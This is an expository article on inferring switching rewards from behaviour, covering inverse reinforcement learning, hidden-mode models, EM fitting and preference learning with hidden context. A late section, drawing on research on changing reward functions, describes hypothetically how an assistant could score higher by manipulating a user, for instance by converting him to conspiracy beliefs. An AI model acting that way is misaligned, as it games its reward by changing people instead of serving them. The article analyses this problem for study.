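# Inferring rewards that switch within one demonstrator's behaviour

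## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and what changes when the reward can switch

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of how a demonstrator (a person, an animal or a machine) behaved and looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, such as 1 for a won game of chess and −1 for a lost one, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Researchers use IRL when nobody can write the reward down, as with many tasks, or when nobody knows it, as with animals. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

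Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator pursues one reward throughout, which is often implausible over a long recording. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, give the example of a hungry mouse that rushes towards the smell of food and, once it has eaten, looks for a quiet spot to rest. They argue that classic laboratory tasks rarely raised this problem because the experimenter set the goal and a decision took tens of seconds at most. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, give an example from robotics, in which a person remotely steers a robot arm to reach, grasp and place within a single demonstration.

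Models of such behaviour keep most of the standard machinery, so that machinery comes first.

### The decision problem and the value of an action

A Markov decision process describes the demonstrator's situation using a set of states s, a set of actions a, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward r(s, a) gives the immediate payoff. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later payoffs. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.3 now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the reward is also fixed, the best action in a given state is the same every time the demonstrator returns to it.

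The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the payoff it brings at once plus the discounted worth of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of each. In some models, V(s′) is the largest action value available in that state. In others, it is a smoothed maximum that allows for noise in later choices as well.

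A perfect maximiser would take the action with the highest Q every time. Real demonstrators are less regular, and under a model of perfect maximisers a single stray step would rule out an otherwise good explanation. Most of the work on switching rewards therefore uses a Boltzmann policy, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

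The sum runs over all actions a′ open to the demonstrator in state s, and σ is a noise scale. When σ is close to zero, the demonstrator almost always chooses the best action; when σ is very large, all actions become equally likely. Economists arrived at the same formula and call it the multinomial logit. Rawat and Rust describe two different assumptions that lead to the same choice probabilities. In economics, the person always picks the best option, but part of the payoff is visible only to that person, so the choices look random to an observer. In machine learning, the demonstrator has a direct preference for varying its actions.

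Dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state cancels everything except their two values:

ln [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / σ

So how often the demonstrator prefers one action to another measures how much more that action is worth to it. This only works because the choices are noisy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a demonstrator that always takes the best action reveals which action is best, but not by how much. The data can't separate the noise scale σ from the size of the rewards, because doubling both σ and every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) therefore omits σ, so the size of its rewards also reflects the noise scale. From here on, σ is 1.

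### From actions back to a reward

In its most common statistical form, IRL asks for the reward that makes the observed actions most likely. Given a record of states and actions, the analyst looks for the r that maximises

Σ ln π_r(a_t | s_t)

where t runs over the steps of the record and π_r is the Boltzmann policy that follows from r. The direct way to do this is by trial. The analyst proposes a reward, works out the action values, turns them into probabilities, looks up the probability of each action the demonstrator really took, and adds the logarithms. Then the analyst adjusts the reward and starts again. There are shortcuts: the solver that Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) build on, in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, reads value differences off the observed action frequencies and gets the reward by solving linear equations.

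To check the result, researchers usually set aside some of the data and compute the held-out log-likelihood, which is the average log-probability that the fitted model gives to the actions in that data. Perfect prediction scores 0, and giving each of two possible actions a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

Many rewards produce the same behaviour, so a high score does not mean that the analyst has found the right one. For example, adding a constant to every payoff leaves the behaviour unchanged. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many unknowns remain once the policy is known. In a grid of 25 cells with five actions in each, the reward has 125 entries, but the policy supplies only 100 independent numbers because the five probabilities in a cell must sum to 1. That leaves 25 unknowns, one for each cell. They prove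 that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward yields both those values and the observed policy.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it. Two rewards that predict the same routes through a maze can also predict different routes after a wall is moved. This matters because predicting behaviour in new surroundings is a large part of the reason for inferring a reward, whereas a record of habits would be enough for imitation in the old ones. Analysts reduce the number of possible rewards by adding assumptions, for instance that the reward depends only on where the demonstrator is, or that the payoff of one action is known.

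### One reward for two goals

Suppose a villager walks down a lane to a well, fills a bucket, and walks home along the same lane. At each step she moves towards her current goal with probability 0.95 and away from it with probability 0.05. An analyst has a record of her positions and steps, with the same number of steps from each leg, and fits a single reward to it.

At any position along the middle of the lane, half of her recorded steps lead towards the well and half towards home. Cao and colleagues proved that some reward reproduces any set of action probabilities as long as none is zero, so an unrestricted fit can match these frequencies exactly. A fixed reward can do no better, because it allows only one set of probabilities for each position, regardless of which way she is going. The fitted policy therefore chooses each direction with equal probability and gives both equal value, so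 she appears indifferent even though she had a strong preference at every moment. This policy scores −0.69 per step, while an observer who knew which leg she was on would score about −0.20.

The fit gets worse for one leg of the walk when that leg supplies fewer of the recorded steps. If two thirds of the steps come from outward walks, the fit gives a step towards the well a probability of 0.65. That describes the outward leg poorly, and it leaves her usual step on the way home with a probability of 0.35, lower than the 0.5 of a coin flip.

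This case is easy to fix by recording whether the bucket is full. With that added to the state, one fixed reward for bringing water home explains both legs of the trip. Thirst, tiredness and changes of mind can't be added in the same way, because the record doesn't show them.

Zhu and colleagues produced the same blurring in a simulation. Their artificial demonstrator starts out across a five-by-five grid towards the far corner, but has a second policy that heads back to the start. Each time it hits a barrier, it changes policy with probability 0.3, and if it is still on the grid at the eighth step, it turns back with probability 0.5. Fitting a single reward gave a policy that mixed the two goals, somewhat closer to the outward one. Fitting two rewards predicted held-out runs nearly as well as the true policies did, given enough of the 1,024 simulated runs to learn from. Because the demonstrator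 was programmed to switch abruptly, the simulation measures how much worse a single reward does when switching is real, but it isn't evidence that any animal behaves this way.

Ashwood and colleagues simulated a task closer to the villager's errand. In their grid, the water cell is the most rewarding place for roughly the first 25 of 50 steps, then its reward declines and the home cell becomes the most rewarding. They model the reward at each moment as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a payoff to every cell, with weights that drift over time. When fitted to 160 of 200 simulated runs, the method recovered both maps and both drifting weights. But a model with three maps predicted the other 40 runs as well as a model with two. They kept two because they had built the simulation with two and wanted to compare the results with it. For recordings of a real animal, the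 true number of maps is unknown.

### Modes and the walker at the junction

Models of abrupt switching add to the decision process a hidden condition that determines which reward the demonstrator pursues at a given step. Researchers call this condition an intention, a goal or a hidden mode; we use "mode" for all of them. Ke and colleagues define a hidden-mode Markov decision process as an ordinary Markov decision process with a finite list of modes, a separate reward for each mode, and a probability of switching from each mode to every other mode at each step. The analyst sees the states and actions but not the modes. A segment is a stretch of behaviour under a single mode.

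In the simplest version, the modes follow a Markov chain, so the next mode depends only on the current one. A model in which an unseen Markov chain produces the observations is called a hidden Markov model. The Markov assumption is convenient but fairly strong, because it makes the chance of leaving a mode the same after two steps as after two hundred. Sheng and colleagues object that such a chain cannot represent fatigue or satiation, which build up over time. Ke and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the chance of a switch depend on where the animal is. The simplest version also assumes that the demonstrator plans as if its current mode will last forever.

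Suppose a walker crosses a town where every junction offers a left or a right turn. She turns left with probability 0.9 when she is heading for the shop and 0.1 when she is heading for the park. Between junctions, she switches goals with probability 0.2, whichever goal she has.

The Boltzmann policy turns these turning probabilities into values. In shop mode,

Q(left) − Q(right) = ln (0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

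and in park mode the difference is −2.2. This is a difference in long-run value, which covers everything that follows from the turn, and it does not yet say what reward she attaches to any particular street.

A goal lasts five junctions on average (1 divided by 0.2), and the chance that she keeps one goal through a walk of ten junctions is 0.8 to the ninth power, about 13 percent. Over a long time, she pursues each goal at half the junctions and turns left half the time. Fitting a single reward to her walks would give a difference in value of zero, as it did for the villager.

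Her left turns still come in runs, unlike the results of a series of coin tosses. Suppose the analyst knows the probabilities above and initially considers both goals equally likely. When she turns left, the probability that she was heading for the shop rises from 0.5 to 0.9. She may have changed her mind by the next junction, so the probability of shop mode there is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the probability of another left turn is 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1, or about 0.69. The single-reward model still gives 0.5. All the information about switching is in this dependence between one turn and the next.

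Usually the analyst knows none of these numbers. The analyst could run ordinary IRL on each mode's steps if the modes were labelled, or work out which mode probably lay behind each step if the rewards were known. Expectation-maximization (EM) handles the lack of both by alternating between the two estimates. It starts from a rough guess, say that the walker turns left with probability 0.6 in one mode and 0.4 in the other. Using that guess and the whole sequence of turns, it computes the probability that each mode was active at each junction, called the mode's responsibility for that step. It then re-estimates the rewards using the responsibilities as weights, so a turn for which the first mode has responsibility 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a turn towards that mode's reward and 0.2 towards the other's. It also uses the responsibilities to re-estimate the switching probability. EM repeats these calculations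 until the estimates settle.

The inference produces two unlabelled rewards and a switching probability. The analyst labels one of the modes "the shop" after looking at where its reward lies.

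## Differences between people and changes within one person

Two rewards found in a set of recordings may belong to two kinds of people or to two conditions of the same person. Suppose two rewards, one for reaching the shop and one for reaching the park, explain well the turns that walkers make in a town. If half the walkers always go to the shop and the others always go to the park, each walker has a type, which is a hidden reward that differs between people but stays fixed for each person. Econometricians call this permanent unobserved heterogeneity. If every walker sometimes goes to the shop and sometimes to the park, each walker moves between modes.

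### Two limits of one model

A single formula covers both possibilities. Let ρ(m) be the probability that a person starts out in mode m, τ(m′ | m) the probability that mode m′ follows mode m, and π(a | s, m) the Boltzmann policy for the reward of mode m. The probability of a person's actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, given the states in which the person took them, is

Σ ρ(m₁) π(a₁ | s₁, m₁) τ(m₂ | m₁) π(a₂ | s₂, m₂) τ(m₃ | m₂) π(a₃ | s₃, m₃) …

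where the sum runs over every possible sequence of modes. If the mode never changes, only sequences that repeat one mode throughout have any probability, and the formula shrinks to

Σ ρ(m) × [π(a₁ | s₁, m) π(a₂ | s₂, m) π(a₃ | s₃, m) …]

with one term for each mode. This is a mixture of fixed types, in which chance assigns a reward once per person, before the first step.

Now suppose that chance picks the mode afresh at every step, with the same probabilities ρ whatever the last mode was. The formula then breaks up into separate factors:

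[Σ ρ(m) π(a₁ | s₁, m)] × [Σ ρ(m) π(a₂ | s₂, m)] × …

Each bracket averages the policies of the modes, so this person behaves exactly like somebody with a single, more blurred policy. Cao and colleagues' proof that every policy giving each action a nonzero probability is reproduced by some fixed reward also applies here, so no amount of data could show that this person has modes.

For the walker with two equally common goals, the switching probability p separates the cases. With p = 0 she is a fixed type. With p = 0.5 her next goal is independent of her present one, and values in between give goals that last for a while. (Above 0.5 she would change her mind more often than a coin toss would make her, and her turns would tend to alternate.)

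Half of all turns in the town are left turns, whatever p is. The cases differ in how often two turns by the same person agree. Two turns agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if she has the same goal at both junctions, and 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if her goals differ. With a switching probability of 0.2, the chance that she has the same goal k junctions later is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^k, where 0.6 is 1 − 2 × 0.2. Two of her turns k junctions apart therefore agree with probability 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.6^k.

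| Junctions between the two turns | Fixed types | Switching, p = 0.2 | Goal redrawn each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.692 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.502 | 0.5 |

An analyst who saw a million people at one junction each could not tell which column is right. Two neighbouring turns per person are enough to rule out redrawing, but not to separate fixed types from switching, because an agreement of 0.692 also fits a town of fixed types with weaker preferences, where half the people turn left with probability 0.81 and half with probability 0.19. A third turn separates the two, because the agreement between turns two junctions apart stays at 0.692 for those fixed types but drops to 0.615 for the switching walker. With three turns from each of 1,000 people, the standard error on each of these rates would be about 1.5 percentage points,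 small enough to detect the gap. Adding more people makes the rates more precise, but the information about switching comes from observing the same person repeatedly.

The junctions in this town are all alike. In a maze or on a road network, where states differ, the analyst has to compare choices made in similar states or compare the observed agreement with what each fitted model predicts.

### One label for each trajectory

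Early methods for several rewards used the mixture of fixed types, but assigned a type to each trajectory (one recorded run, such as a single drive) instead of each person. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) use EM to infer which of K rewards produced each trajectory. Each responsibility covers a whole trajectory instead of a single step. The algorithm computes it by multiplying the probabilities that a reward's policy gives to every action in the trajectory, then weighting the product by its current estimate of how common that reward is.

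One experiment used a five-by-five grid with puddles, with five trajectories from a demonstrator who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. Given five clusters, the algorithm found two distinct policies and three copies, and it divided the ambiguous trajectories between clusters.

The method doesn't depend on who produced a trajectory. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues start with the example of a single driver who heads safely for the store one day and rushes to a meeting on another. In their highway simulation, one person played all four "experts", from a safe driver to one who hit every car. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a prior that leaves the number of rewards open. They too assume no knowledge of which agent produced which trajectory, though they acknowledge that one agent's reward may change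 with the situation. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, say that varied demonstrations can come from several users or from one person with a short attention span who can't perform a task consistently. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, also use one model for both an expert with different tasks and different experts with the same task.

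An analyst can predict the next trajectory from the same pool without knowing which driver made each trip, but needs that information to make a claim about people. If the clusters are types of driver, two trips by one driver should always fall in the same cluster. If drivers pick a goal afresh each day, one driver's trips on different days will match no more often than trips by two different drivers.

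Clustering causes worse errors when one trajectory contains two goals, a case Choi and Kim rule out by assumption. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes people sorting onions who may switch between techniques, one of them faster and less accurate. A long recording of such work could easily contain both. Suppose the walker makes seven left turns on her way to the shop, changes her mind, and makes three right turns towards the park. An analyst who knows both policies but assumes one goal for the whole walk multiplies the odds of "shop" by 9 for each left turn and divides them by 9 for each right turn. That leaves odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, that she was heading for the shop all along. This calculation ignores the order of the turns, which is the only evidence of a switch. A switching model with the correct probabilities gives a 97 percent chance that she was heading for the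 park at the last junction.

If she had made five turns of each kind, EM would assign the walk equally to the two clusters, and neither would fit it well. Each would have an average log-likelihood of −1.20 per turn, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. Given enough such walks and a spare cluster, EM would probably use the spare cluster to represent a third kind of walker with no preference, even though no such walker exists.

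*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) lets the reward change within a trajectory. Its model becomes the clustering method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues when the probability of a change is zero. The paper compares the two on GPS records of 59 Singapore taxis with the same origin and destination. The switching model learned one reward for driving directly and another for a detour along particular roads. Clustering, also with two rewards, produced two versions of the direct drive and missed the detour.

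The switching model also gave the trips a higher likelihood. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model includes clustering as a special case and Nguyen and colleagues scored it on all 59 trips, including those they had used to fit it. Finding the detour is more persuasive, but with one trip per taxi, the data can't show whether some drivers detour habitually and others rarely do.

### People who differ and also switch

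Nguyen and colleagues assume that all the drivers share two rewards and switch between them by the same rule. Real groups may be less uniform, in which case pooling their data can give misleading results.

Suppose half the walkers change goals with probability 0.05 at each junction and the other half with probability 0.4. Across all walkers, neighbouring turns agree with probability 0.676, the same as if everyone switched with probability 0.225. But if everyone did, turns five junctions apart would agree with probability 0.516. The true figure is 0.595, because the walkers who rarely switch still tend to make matching turns at that distance, while the other walkers' turns are practically unrelated. An analyst who assumed one switching probability for everyone might well add a longer-lasting third mode to explain the difference.

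There is also more than one possible explanation if agreement stays above 0.5 however far apart the turns are. Agreement levels off at 0.58 if a quarter of the walkers never switch and the rest divide their time equally between the goals. It also levels off at 0.58 if everybody switches, but half the walkers spend three quarters of their time heading for the shop and the other half spend three quarters of theirs heading for the park. Long records of individual walkers distinguish the two cases, because the walkers' shares of left turns cluster around 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in the first case and around 0.7 and 0.3 in the second.

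People may also differ in which modes they have. One walker may alternate between the shop and the park, and another between the shop and the library. A shared list of three modes covers both if each walker has her own switching probabilities, with zero probability of switching to the place she never visits. However, K modes require estimating K(K − 1) switching probabilities per person, which is six for three modes and 20 for five, and a rare switch may occur only once or twice in a person's whole record.

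Researchers usually pool people because each person provides little data. Rajasekaran and colleagues note that the routes one traveller takes in a week may be too few for reliable statistics. A reasonable compromise is to assume that everyone has the same rewards but let the switching probabilities vary between people, so that everyone's steps towards the shop help to estimate the same reward. This fails if "the shop" is a bakery for one walker and a hardware store for another, because the pooled reward then describes neither.

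### Raters who answer differently on different days

The data used to train chatbots has the same ambiguity. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a utility to each answer by assuming that the raters follow a Boltzmann policy. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the ratings depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects the rater's judgement but isn't an input to the fitted model. The rater's identity is hidden context if the developers pool the data anonymously. So are the day of the week, if it matters to the rater, and the noise in one person's judgement.

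In their analysis, the context is drawn at random separately for each comparison, so the fitted utility depends only on how often each answer wins. A pool in which 80 percent of raters always prefer short answers therefore gives the same utility as one in which every rater prefers them on four days out of five.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted utility ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others. This can differ from ranking them by average value. A rater might be in a hurry on four days out of five, when a short answer is worth 1 to her and a long one 0. On the fifth day she is studying, and the long answer is worth 10 and the short one 0. Averaged over the days, the long answer is worth 2 and the short one 0.8, but the short one gets the higher fitted utility because it wins 80 percent of the comparisons. In their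 own example, the preferences differ between people instead of between days. Most users of a college-admissions chatbot would rather not read about grants for low-income students, and they outvote the few who badly need the information.

Developers could tell which situation they are in by asking the same raters the same question again. In this noise-free example, raters with fixed preferences always repeat their answer. If each rater's preference instead varies independently from day to day, answers given on two different days agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Neither check is possible if the data don't record who answered.

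Even then, the developers would not know how strong a preference each answer reflects. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Labelling the modes wouldn't solve the problem in their noise-free setting, where a slight preference and a desperate need produce the same answer. If choices are noisy, the analyst can measure strength of preference within a mode, but can compare it across modes only by assuming that choices are equally noisy in both.

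They also fitted models that predict a spread of utilities for each answer instead of a single number, to detect hidden context. In one dataset, raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 53 percent of the variation in utility when the model was fitted to the combined data, against 89 percent for the helpfulness half and 77 percent for the harmlessness half. Such a drop is a sign of hidden context, but it could come either from raters who disagree with each other or from raters who change from day to day.

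### Which mode to act for

Whether two rewards are types or modes matters most when somebody acts on them. If two residents want a footpath in different places and the town can afford only one, it has to weigh one resident's reward against the other's, for example by a vote or by adding up utilities. With one person, it is also possible that only one of the two modes deserves to count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who for the sake of her health asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to disregard this and order fast food.

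Another difference from aggregating over people, they point out, is that an assistant's actions can change which reward the person has. The assistant can therefore raise its score by changing the person instead of serving them.

Many switches raise no such problem. Carroll and colleagues think satiation generally shouldn't count as a change of reward, since a person who refuses a second breakfast hasn't changed her mind about breakfast. The same goes for the mouse that eats and then looks for somewhere to rest. A conflict arises only when two rewards assign different values to the same event. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward the person might come to have.

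In the simplest example in "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions", an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural views. Bob rates an exposure at −100 when he is unconverted and at +100 when he is a believer. If the assistant maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, converting him gives a higher total than leaving him alone from the third exposure on. If it maximises his initial reward, it leaves an unconverted Bob alone, but it keeps showing the theories to a Bob who starts as a believer and reconverts him if he recovers. The paper compares eight rules of this kind and finds a fault in each.

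| Rule | Reward that judges each step | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one the person has at that step | Favours pushing people into modes that are easier to satisfy |
| Final | The one the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections to the change |
| Initial | The one the person started with | Locks in old wishes, even if the person later suffers for them |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural course |
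| Constrained real-time | The current one, with influence on later rewards forbidden | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic | The current one, looking a single step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged | One that the designers consider correct | Requires somebody to decide which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | All of them: each must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

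These faults come from small constructed examples, which show that each rule can go wrong but not how often it would with real users. Carroll and colleagues are themselves cautiously optimistic, on the grounds that people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

One reward can cover every mode if the mode is part of the state, as with the villager's bucket. Carroll and colleagues argue that this either adopts the real-time rule under another name or leaves open which rule to use. Their argument applies directly to models with hidden modes. Adding up rewards according to the current mode may describe a demonstrator's behaviour well, but an assistant that maximised the same sum would have the same incentive as it has with Bob.

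Another possibility is to average the rewards, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do when acting on a new trajectory whose goal is uncertain. They weight each cluster's reward by its probability and compute the best policy for the average. That makes sense for a driver who has one goal that the analyst doesn't know. But if the analyst weighted Alice's two modes by how often each occurs, nine evenings of fast food would outweigh one resolution to eat better.

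Alice's behaviour in each mode also doesn't show which mode she would want to prevail. IRL infers the fast-food reward from what she does when she wants fast food, and those choices may not reveal what she thinks of her diet at other times. Her original request is more informative because she made it while she wanted to eat well, and it covered what the assistant should do when she no longer did.

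## Hidden Markov reward models and how they are fitted

An analyst has to find Alice's modes in a record of what she did before anyone can decide which mode to act for. One way is to use expectation-maximization (EM) to fit a hidden Markov reward model, in which the modes follow a Markov chain. Economists use the same idea to model repeated choices that depend on something they can't observe.

### The full model

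The model has K modes, each with its own reward and Boltzmann policy π(a | s, m). As before, ρ(m) is the probability of starting in mode m, and the transition matrix has entries τ(m′ | m), the probability that mode m′ follows mode m.

The likelihood of a trajectory is a sum over all possible sequences of modes, and each sequence contributes the product

ρ(m₁) π(a₁ | s₁, m₁) × τ(m₂ | m₁) π(a₂ | s₂, m₂) × τ(m₃ | m₂) π(a₃ | s₃, m₃) × …

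The probability of the full record also includes a factor P(s′ | s, a) for each move between states, but these factors don't depend on the mode, so they cancel when the analyst compares one sequence of modes with another.

With two modes and 500 steps there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible mode sequences, or about 10¹⁵⁰, which is too many to add up one at a time. Maximising the likelihood directly is also awkward, because the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate terms and the best value of each parameter depends on all the others. If the analyst knew the modes, the likelihood would be a single product, and its logarithm would be a simple sum.

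### How EM splits the problem

EM works with the average of that simple sum. Let g(t, m) be the responsibility of mode m for step t, and let x(t, m, m′) be the probability, given the whole record, that the mode was m at step t − 1 and m′ at step t. The analyst computes both using the current parameters, then averages the logarithm of the product over all sequences of modes, weighting each sequence by its probability given the record. Every term in the logarithm involves either one mode or two neighbouring ones, so the average comes to

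J = Σ g(1, m) ln ρ(m) + Σ x(t, m, m′) ln τ(m′ | m) + Σ g(t, m) ln π(a_t | s_t, m)

with sums over modes, steps and trajectories. The initial probabilities appear only in the first sum, the transition matrix only in the second, and the rewards only in the third. Zhu and colleagues prove that maximising J therefore amounts to solving the three problems separately. The third also breaks into K independent problems, one for each reward.

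Raising J always raises the likelihood. The log-likelihood equals J minus a second average, that of the log-probability of the modes given the actions. This second average is already at its maximum under the current parameters, because draws from a distribution have their highest average log-probability under that same distribution. Changing the parameters cannot increase it, so the log-likelihood rises at least as much as J.

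The first two problems have exact solutions. If some probabilities must sum to 1, a weighted sum of their logarithms is largest when each probability is proportional to its weight. The new ρ(m) is therefore the average of g(1, m) over the trajectories, and the new transition matrix is

τ(m′ | m) = Σ x(t, m, m′) / Σ g(t − 1, m)

where both sums run from the second step to the last. The numerator is the expected number of moves from m to m′, and the denominator is the expected number of steps in m that had a successor.

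The third problem is ordinary IRL with weights: for each mode, find the reward that maximises Σ g(t, m) ln π(a_t | s_t, m).

### The forward and backward passes

The analyst still needs g and x, and a procedure called the forward-backward pass computes them without listing the sequences. Statisticians call EM with this pass the Baum-Welch algorithm. The forward part computes α(t, m), the probability of seeing all the actions up to step t and being in mode m at that step:

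α(1, m) = ρ(m) π(a₁ | s₁, m)

α(t, m′) = π(a_t | s_t, m′) Σ α(t − 1, m) τ(m′ | m)

The backward part starts from the end of the record and computes β(t, m), the probability of all the actions after step t if the mode at step t is m. It is 1 at the last step, and before that

β(t, m) = Σ τ(m′ | m) π(a_{t+1} | s_{t+1}, m′) β(t + 1, m′)

The product α(t, m) β(t, m), divided by its sum over the modes, is the responsibility g(t, m).

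Suppose the walker turns left, left and right, and the analyst already knows the correct probabilities. The walker starts with either goal with probability 0.5, switches goals with probability 0.2, and turns left with probability 0.9 when heading to the shop and 0.1 when heading to the park. The forward values at the first junction are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the shop and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the park. At the second junction they are (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.333 and (0.45 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.013. The third turn is a right, so the final factor is now 0.1 for the shop and 0.9 for the park.

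| Junction | Turn | α, shop | α, park | β, shop | β, park | Responsibility of park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.4500 | 0.0500 | 0.202 | 0.106 | 0.06 |
| 2 | left | 0.3330 | 0.0130 | 0.260 | 0.740 | 0.10 |
| 3 | right | 0.0269 | 0.0693 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |

The two forward values in the last row add up to 0.0962, which is the likelihood of the three turns. The probability that she was heading for the park at the third junction is 0.0693 / 0.0962, or 0.72.

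The backward pass uses later actions to revise the mode probabilities at earlier steps. Given only the two left turns, the probability of park mode at the second junction is 0.013 / 0.346, or 0.04. The right turn that follows raises it to 0.10, because she may already have switched to park mode at the second junction and turned left there by mistake.

The pair probabilities x combine a forward value, a transition probability, a policy probability and a backward value. The probability that she switched from shop to park just before the third junction is 0.333 × 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.0962 = 0.62, and just before the second it is 0.07. The expected number of switches out of shop mode is therefore 0.69. Of the first two junctions, the expected number she spent in shop mode is 1.84, so the new estimate of the probability of leaving it is 0.69 / 1.84, or 0.375. For the reward, the three turns count towards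 shop mode with weights of 0.94, 0.90 and 0.28. The estimated probability of a left turn in shop mode is then 0.87, and its value advantage falls from 2.2 to ln (0.87 / 0.13), about 1.9.

Updating all the parameters once in this way raises the likelihood of the walk from 0.096 to 0.21, even though the analyst started with the true values. Three turns are too few to estimate anything, so EM fits chance patterns in them. With many walks, the analyst adds up the expected counts across all of them before dividing.

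### Cutting a trajectory into segments

Responsibilities describe each step separately. To divide a trajectory into segments, an analyst can instead use the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of modes. It works like the forward pass, but replaces the sum over previous modes with the largest term and records which mode supplied it. At the last step, it picks the mode with the highest score and traces the record backwards to recover the sequence.

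For the moves left, left, right, the most probable sequence of goals is shop, shop, park, with 61 percent of the total probability. The sequence shop, shop, shop is second, with 27 percent.

The two methods can disagree. If the walker turns left, right and left, the responsibility of park mode at the middle junction is 0.53, so labelling each step with its most probable mode gives two changes of goal. The Viterbi algorithm labels the whole walk "shop" and treats the right turn as a slip. That sequence has a probability of 45 percent, against 25 percent for shop, park, shop. The other sequences with park mode at the middle junction are individually unlikely, but together they raise its responsibility above one half. Responsibilities are the better guide to how often a mode occurs, while the Viterbi sequence gives a coherent account of one trajectory. Both segmentations should be read with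 their probabilities, since even the most probable sequence here has a less than even chance of being correct.

### Switching that depends on the place

Nguyen and colleagues took up a question from the early IRL literature: if no single reward fits a demonstrator's behaviour, are there "locally consistent" rewards that each fit part of it? Their example is a driver taking the highway to lunch who changes his route when an electronic toll comes into effect. In their model, the probability of a switch depends on the current state, because a constant probability would not capture the link between the toll and the switch.

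They estimate this dependence in one of two ways. The simpler way is to keep a separate transition matrix for every state and apply the update above to the steps that fall in that state. It provides no estimate for states the demonstrator never visited. The alternative describes each state by a few features f(s), such as the presence of a barrier, and gives the switch from m to m′ the probability

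τ(m′ | s, m) = exp(ω(m, m′) · f(s)) / [1 + Σ exp(ω(m, k) · f(s))]

where ω(m, m′) is a list of weights to estimate, and the sum runs over all the modes k except one reference mode, which gets the remaining probability. This has no closed-form update, so they improve the weights by gradient ascent. In return, the formula applies to any state whose features the analyst can observe, and it needs fewer numbers. For two rewards on a road network of 193 segments, separate matrices have 386 free probabilities. With two features per segment, the formula has four weights.

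The rewards are also weighted sums of features. Since the reward weights affect behaviour through the action values, each gradient step requires solving the decision problem again. Nguyen and colleagues compute the value of the next state by averaging its action values, weighted by the Boltzmann choice probabilities. This keeps the policy smooth enough to differentiate.

Setting the probability of staying in the same mode to 1 and keeping the transition matrix fixed reduces the model to trajectory clustering. Updates would leave the matrix unchanged anyway, because x contains τ as a factor, so entries that start at zero stay at zero.

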